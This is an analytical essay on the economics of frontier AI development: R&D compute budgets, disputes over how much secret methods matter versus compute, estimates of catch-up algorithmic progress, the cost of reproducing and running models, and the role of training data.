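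These numbers are far smaller than what companies spend. At the prices and utilisation assumed for a final run, $5 billion buys 2–4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several million times what the FlashAttention experiments used. The gap is partly because Barnett counted only experiments in published papers. He left out failed attempts and the later work of showing that a method still helps at scale, which he says may often take much more compute than the original research. He also excluded post-training methods and anything companies keep secret.

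A cap on all the computing power a research group uses would restrict it more than his figures suggest, because failed experiments would count towards the cap too. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

Excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the compute used to develop each innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median for these innovations will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which costs $1.2–2.4 million at the prices above. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but few university groups could do so routinely.

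### How companies divide their spending

Compute for R&D was the largest expense at MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, and probably at Anthropic too, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of their costs. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, which did not separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
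|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other costs | 30% | 43% | 38% |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. Both depended on outside money, because R&D compute cost MiniMax 2.7 times its revenue and Z.ai nearly seven times its revenue. At Anthropic, it cost about 90 per cent of revenue.

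Anthropic's position has since improved. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that compute went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more on research compute in those six months than in all of 2025, and its revenue more than covered its compute spending. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

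Anthropic has also published some figures on how it divides its research compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI systems perform, and how well people oversee those systems. Anthropic wrote that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

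Safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The outlet put "AI-driven" research and development at about 12 per cent but did not explain what counted as AI-driven. Neither figure separates experiments from final runs. The week may also not be typical, because one large run starting or ending could change the proportions.

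OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of its fleet at the end of that year would be equivalent to almost 900,000 H100s. Epoch estimates that a million H100s could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. MiniMax's full-year research compute budget, $141 million, would barely pay for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the lowest prices in the worked example.

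## How much secret methods matter

Companies pay for experiments partly to find methods that their rivals lack. If those methods improve models a lot, a newcomer with plenty of chips would still fall behind, although a leak could help it catch up quickly. If the gains are small, secrecy matters little and the company with the most compute should lead.

Two statements from 2026 seem to conflict on how much secret methods matter. In February, researchers at MIT concluded that training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. In December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

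### How the MIT study separated compute from methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. Then they fitted this equation:

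log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y ÷ (1 − y)). Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better one company's models perform than small developers' models trained with the same compute in the same period. It covers more than secret algorithms, because better data, skilled engineering and help from a larger "teacher" model would raise it too. The remainder is specific to each model.

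Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. This means a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last to get the same score.

### What the study found

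Mertens and colleagues first used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor explains the differences between models. This method adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation across all models and 45 per cent among ten major developers. Developer effects explained 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the sample, and shared progress 3 to 10 per cent. The equation left 32 to 47 per cent unexplained.

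The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from a separate calculation about the best models. The top model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, with a score of 30.2 per cent, and GPT-4.5 in the last, with 84.6 per cent. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. Between the two models, the log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, so by this calculation it could explain the whole improvement on its own. Shared progress contributed 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

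Methods mattered more below the frontier. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 per cent had taken 10^23.1 FLOP to train. By the end of the study, 10^21.4 FLOP was enough, one-fiftieth as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After controlling for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

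Companies differed by up to 61-fold, but some of the estimates are much more reliable than others. The ranges below are based on the study's standard errors. They assume the value of compute is known exactly, so the true ranges are wider.

| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
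| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The evidence for a company advantage is strongest for Nvidia and Microsoft, which were known in this period for small models. The data cannot show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI train more efficiently than small developers.

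### Why the frontier result is weaker than it looks

The study measured a 5,000-fold rise in frontier compute in under two years, although the largest training runs were growing only about fivefold a year. The compute figures for both the start and the end of that period are doubtful.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period. GPT-4 must be missing from the sample, because it was far stronger than Llama 2 70B, which appears as the period's best model. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times that of Llama 2 70B. Starting from GPT-4 would cut the measured growth from 5,000-fold to about 200-fold.

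Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They took the figure from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes guesses about closed models, and acknowledged that its numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips and training time implies only 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 35 per cent utilisation and 16-bit numbers. If the true figure was 2 × 10²⁶, GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4. In the study's equation, that tenfold increase adds 0.79 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 0.69 from shared progress.

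Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's figures and found that compute still contributed most. In that version, DeepSeek-V3 was the best model of the last period, and frontier compute grew 80-fold. But they gave DeepSeek-V3 about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the compute used for Llama 2 70B.

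With that correction, extra compute explains about 0.5 of a 1.8 rise in log-odds, or a little over a quarter. This figure is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the equation. Still, mixture of experts is a method for saving compute, so counting the idle parameters makes the saving look like extra compute and overstates how much compute explains. It also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

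The estimate of shared progress is also unstable. Among major developers, it falls from 7.5-fold to about twofold, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. Among the 61 largest models from those developers, it rises to about 50-fold, and each tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. In the full sample, all the shared progress appears by the second period, and none appears between then and March 2025.

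One possible reason is that many of the models are modified copies. The researchers traced 770 of the models on their main leaderboard to 211 base models. If somebody uploads a modified 2023 model in 2025, it counts as a 2025 model even though its pretraining used older methods.

### What the efficiency figures measure

A developer can look efficient on MMLU-Pro by training on material that resembles exam questions. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text in the style of textbooks, which may partly explain their high scores. Their advantage could be real for academic questions but much smaller for other work, such as long programming tasks.

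Mertens and colleagues checked their results on a second benchmark, the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Compute was again the largest factor at the frontier, at 73 to 75 per cent. Shared progress rose to 11-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggested that some developers had deliberately targeted mathematics.

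A developer starting from nothing could not have achieved the 50-fold fall in compute for a fixed score, because it depended on already having a suitable larger model. The low figure comes from Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by removing parts of a model with 15 billion parameters and training the rest to imitate the original. The study's 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train Minitron on about 100 billion tokens, which covers the imitation stage. Training the original model took hundreds of times as much compute.

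The study's best-supported finding is that developers get very different results from the same compute, especially with small models. The study does not establish that compute explains nearly all progress at the frontier.

### How Kaplan could reach the opposite conclusion

Kaplan was writing about a later period and about reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included those models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, although compute remained the largest factor.

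OpenAI's models show how much this exclusion could matter. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, two weeks before Kaplan's article. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

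Some of those gains came from the compute used for reinforcement learning rather than from better methods. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that later training stages matter a lot, but the estimate does not separate the effect of better reinforcement learning from the effect of more of it.

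OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from data on 13 models that it fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used much more compute. If so, the faster fall came from both better methods and larger runs.

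The two sides also compared different things. Mertens and colleagues compared models from many developers, and models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th. Compute differences that large dominate a comparison between models. A method that every developer adopts at once explains none of the differences between models, even if it makes them all much better.

Kaplan was comparing successive models, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. When final training runs grow slowly, better methods and data have to account for most of the improvement. McCandlish also credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). But Anthropic found those algorithms through experiments, which need a lot of compute, so compute can still largely determine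 which company has the best methods even if it matters less in each final run.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

Some methods help more as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. Extrapolation puts the factor at about 91 at the scale its inventors used in 2017. The full gain required both the new design and the extra compute.

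Other methods make larger runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping utilisation steady on ever larger clusters takes constant engineering work. Outsiders don't see this work, only that the company used more compute. Patel and Han (2026) similarly argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made more compute usable.

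A company could measure how much new methods and additional compute each contribute to progress by training models with old and new methods at old and new amounts of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company uses 10²⁵ FLOP for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Tests show that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. The total gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, with about equal contributions from the new methods and the additional compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5.

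Davidson wants companies to publish such results. The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic are not enough, because they plot loss against time rather than compute. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the two companies' loss levels can't be compared.

To measure how much secrecy matters, somebody would have to train a model with the best public methods and the same compute as a frontier model, then compare the two on tests that neither developer had targeted. Even a complete set of the tests described above would not measure this, because a company's new methods include published ones.

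The timing of capability gains at OpenAI and Anthropic gives some indirect evidence of how long a company can stay ahead on methods. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist wrote that Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025, and asked whether this was the same improvement in reinforcement learning arriving later. If so, a well-funded rival needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method whose existence was public. The data are sparse, though, and a shortage of compute or different priorities could also have delayed Anthropic.

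### Secrets that fit in a few lines of code

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some AI secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

A short change to a program can easily be worth $100 million to a large company. OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, so a change that made all of that computing just over 1 per cent more efficient would have saved that much. The same change would save a newcomer only $1–3 million on a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Such a secret is therefore worth most to companies that already have a lot of compute.

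A whole collection of secrets could matter much more. If a leader's methods together made training ten times as efficient, a newcomer without them would need 10²⁷ FLOP to match a model that took the leader 10²⁶. At the rental prices used earlier, the newcomer's final run would cost $1.2–2.4 billion instead of $120–240 million.

A secret method that fits in a few lines of code is much harder to protect than a model's parameters, because it takes up less than a kilobyte and a researcher can remember the idea behind it. A large model's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a company can watch for large transfers as well as restrict access. Companies can sue former employees who pass on trade secrets, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

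A leak also reveals the results of expensive tests. Thousands of plausible changes to a training program are only a few lines long, and a rival that learns which one a leading company uses in its final training runs can skip much of the search. But a method that works well with the leader's other methods may help little without them.

The companies act as if such information is valuable. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that even OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

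Leaks help a rival catch up more than they help it build superintelligence first, because it can only steal methods that someone has already discovered. A rival with a steady source inside the leading company could learn of each discovery soon after it was made, but it would still need enough chips to use the method before the leader advanced further.

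## How quickly a known capability becomes cheaper to reproduce

Even without leaks, matching an older model takes less compute every year. If the first model with some capability took C₀ FLOP to train, the least compute that can reach the same capability t years later is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

Here g is the yearly rate of catch-up progress. The compute requirement halves every seven and a half months at g = 3 and every two months at g = 60.

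Researchers can estimate g, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year, directly or indirectly. The direct method is to choose a capability score, list each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. For example, if one model took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the score and another took 10²⁴ FLOP 18 months later, g is 10^(12/18), or about 4.6. The indirect method is to estimate how much of the improvement in models came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Published central estimates of g range from about 3 to 60.

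### From threefold to sixfold a year

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact result as 2.83-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. It also cites a criticism that the most efficient models tended to be the largest, which may have inflated the total about tenfold. Correcting for that would lower the yearly rate to a little over twofold. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

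Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced a newer estimate from the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gave each model a capability score based on many benchmarks and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. k is estimated by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, because a developer trains a family with one recipe. Three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's score, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

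Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. Extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so under the equation, more of the progress comes from methods. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1- to 50-fold. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, the central rate fell to about 3-fold.

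Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, although a newcomer can use existing models to train its own. This doesn't seem to have understated the rate much, because they got about fivefold a year when they put those models back in. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues measured for a low exam score works out at a similar rate, about sixfold a year.

### The 60-fold estimate and its critics

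The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper applies the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. It calculates a separate rate for each of about a dozen capability levels.

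The rate was between 5- and 70-fold a year for most levels, but twofold for one and 30,000-fold for another. The median was 16-fold. An average weighted toward the levels the analyst trusted most was 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result, especially Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Later models could easily be more efficient than these. The critic suggested calculating separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

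The analyst repeated the calculation without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The rates for three capability levels that neither model had affected were also 16- to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.

For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach the 30,000-fold level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The two companies had been training with different efficiency all along, and nobody had discovered a tenfold saving in that week. The method also uses the lowest compute figure at each level, so any model whose compute Epoch has underestimated can set the trend.

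Other biases also raise the estimate. Training aimed at benchmark tasks can inflate newer models' scores, as it may have in the MIT study. The training total also leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models do when they answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model was more expensive to use, because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per token.

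MIRI's overall forecast for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 200-fold. The critic thought threefold was too low and forecast about 13-fold on the same index, but expected the index to exaggerate real progress. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also tried the direct method and found a median of about 10-fold, with results from 2- to 400-fold. A rate between 5- and 20-fold fits most of this evidence for 2023 to 2025, at least for benchmark scores. A sustained rate of 60-fold looks unlikely.

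### What a 10²⁶ FLOP capability would cost two years later

Small differences in g lead to large differences in what a follower needs within two years. Suppose a developer reaches some capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs $120–240 million at the rental prices used for the final run. The table shows what the most efficient follower would need after two years if those prices stayed the same.

| Yearly rate (g) | Compute needed | Cost of the final run | H100s for a 100-day run | Who could afford it |
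|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $13–27 million | 3,700 | A well-funded start-up or a national laboratory |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.3–6.7 million | 920 | A small start-up or a group of universities |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | $470,000–940,000 | 130 | A university group with a large grant |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | $33,000–67,000 | 9 | A small business or a wealthy hobbyist |

At 16-fold, the follower would not need a data centre, since volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet with slightly more compute than that. At 60-fold, the follower would have enough compute to train a model with about 3 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. A model that small can store far fewer facts than a large one, so it might match the original on reasoning tests but probably not on every kind of test.

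These costs cover only the final training runs. If a follower spent as much on experiments per dollar of final training as MiniMax or Z.ai did, its total compute bill would be four to eight times higher, or $60–220 million at g = 3 and $150,000–540,000 at g = 60. The formula also describes the least compute anyone needs, so a team with weaker methods or less experience would need more.

### Why small developers gain less than the averages suggest

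Developers with large budgets benefit more from methods that become more effective as training runs grow. In an invented example from Davidson, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer training at the larger scale would cut its costs by three-quarters, while one training at the smaller scale would save less than a tenth.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether such scale-dependent methods could explain the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper. They first built a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so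 the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total gain to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Correcting the balance between model size and data cut it another 3.7-fold. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The earlier recommendation had wasted little compute in small runs but wasted much more in large ones.

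Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, including 2.6-fold from everything else. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they put the total over the same period at perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from a decade of better chips and only about 1.3-fold a year. They concluded that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

GPT-2 is an example of slow progress at small scale. OpenAI trained it in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a model that cost $73 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of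 operations needed for training. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is well below the estimates for more capable models.

Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the architecture used as the baseline. Suppose developers adopt mixture of experts, which doubles the efficiency of a transformer, and then only train larger models. Their efficiency would appear to rise by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it would double only once relative to ordinary transformers. Today's newcomers start with transformers, so they already have much of the historical gain.

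The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond that. A small error in the estimate of how quickly LSTMs improve with compute would change the totals considerably. Researchers might also have found better settings for LSTMs if they had spent years tuning them. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

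Davidson thinks scale-dependence distorts the companies' own measurements only slightly, because they probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for their training compute to grow much. That reasoning does not apply to a newcomer with a thousandth of the leader's compute. The table's lowest rows rest on the assumption that methods developed for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP keep their full value at 10²² or 10²³, and some methods probably do not.

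### Wider access and a moving frontier

Even if every developer gained equally, falling costs would not close the gap with the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of operations a budget buys, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a gives the performance those operations produce, and it improves as methods get better. Progress in either lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance a given budget buys (the performance effect).

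Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet afford to develop a given capability. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller company, then the individual. By then the large company has developed something better. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, but the developers that once led on that test could use the same efficiency gains to build stronger systems.

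The length of the wait follows from the catch-up formula. If the leader has R times as much compute as a follower, both use the same methods and neither changes its budget, the follower reaches the leader's present capability after:

ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years

For a tenfold gap in compute, the delay is 25 months at g = 3, 15 months at g = 6, 10 months at g = 16 and less than 7 months at g = 60. A hundredfold gap doubles these times. Faster progress shortens the delay but does not remove the gap.

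In practice, leading developers also increase their budgets. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Pilz and colleagues add that growing secrecy widens the gap between leaders and followers. OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4's.

The gap between the leader and other developers can close where better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings almost no benefit. But in financial trading or a lawsuit, a slight advantage can decide the outcome, so a leader could profit from even a small gap.

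A model that can help design a biological weapon is no less dangerous once a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare before others can reproduce them, though less time if g is high. They suggest using the leaders' stronger models for defence, such as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, but warn that attackers may keep the advantage in fields such as biotechnology.

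### The cost of using a model

The price of using a model can fall even when training does not get cheaper. A developer can train a large model at great expense and then use it to train a small one that is cheap to run. Prices also fall as chips improve and competition reduces profit margins.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fell 75-fold a year just after a capability appeared, but the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies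 can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so their figures include the longer answers of reasoning models. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked at open-weight models, which sell for close to cost because many companies can offer them. After they also allowed for cheaper hardware, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

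That threefold rate matches the 2024 estimate for training, but this may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the saving in using models to small models trained on the outputs of increasingly capable large ones.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examined 3,208 models and found a much smaller fall, with the quality-adjusted price of AI services roughly halving each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The results probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score, while Zhu measured prices across the market. Zhu's estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but shifted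 the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the main estimate of 0.73.

The strongest models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks they studied rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. A newcomer that trained an equivalent model would still have needed the chips to run it at that setting.

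## Training data

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls each year, partly because training data improves. A newcomer without good data would therefore need more compute than developers who have it. Developers use five main kinds of data: text from the public web, text that they license or hold privately, examples that experts write for them, automatically checked tasks for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data that other models generate.

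### How much better data has mattered

Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) argues that better data may account for most of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. It draws mainly on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few changes to algorithms had made a large difference in recent years. The main exceptions, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, themselves depend on good datasets.

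Epoch finds the part of the argument about synthetic data and distillation most convincing. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capability with 3 per cent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. But Epoch is not sure that synthetic data and distillation fully explain the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. It concludes that methods that work better at larger scale probably matter too.

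Patel and Han collected published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Because these gains overlapped, using the newest data and recipe together cut compute by about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

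The experiment supports Epoch's view for small models, but its largest runs used only a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Their result is encouraging for newcomers in one respect, because all the collections were public and anyone could have got the 12-fold saving by downloading them.

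### How much text a training run needs

The DeepMind team that corrected the balance between model size and data in 2022 put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining this ratio with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives:

tokens = √(tokens per parameter × FLOP ÷ 6)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 18 trillion tokens to train a model with about 900 billion parameters. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion, because a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as many tokens.

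Most developers now use far more text per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Epoch AI lists 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 70B in 2024 and 484 per active parameter for the Chinese model Kimi K2 in 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, or 673 tokens per active parameter. Nesov's latest guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is 60.

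| Tokens per active parameter | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
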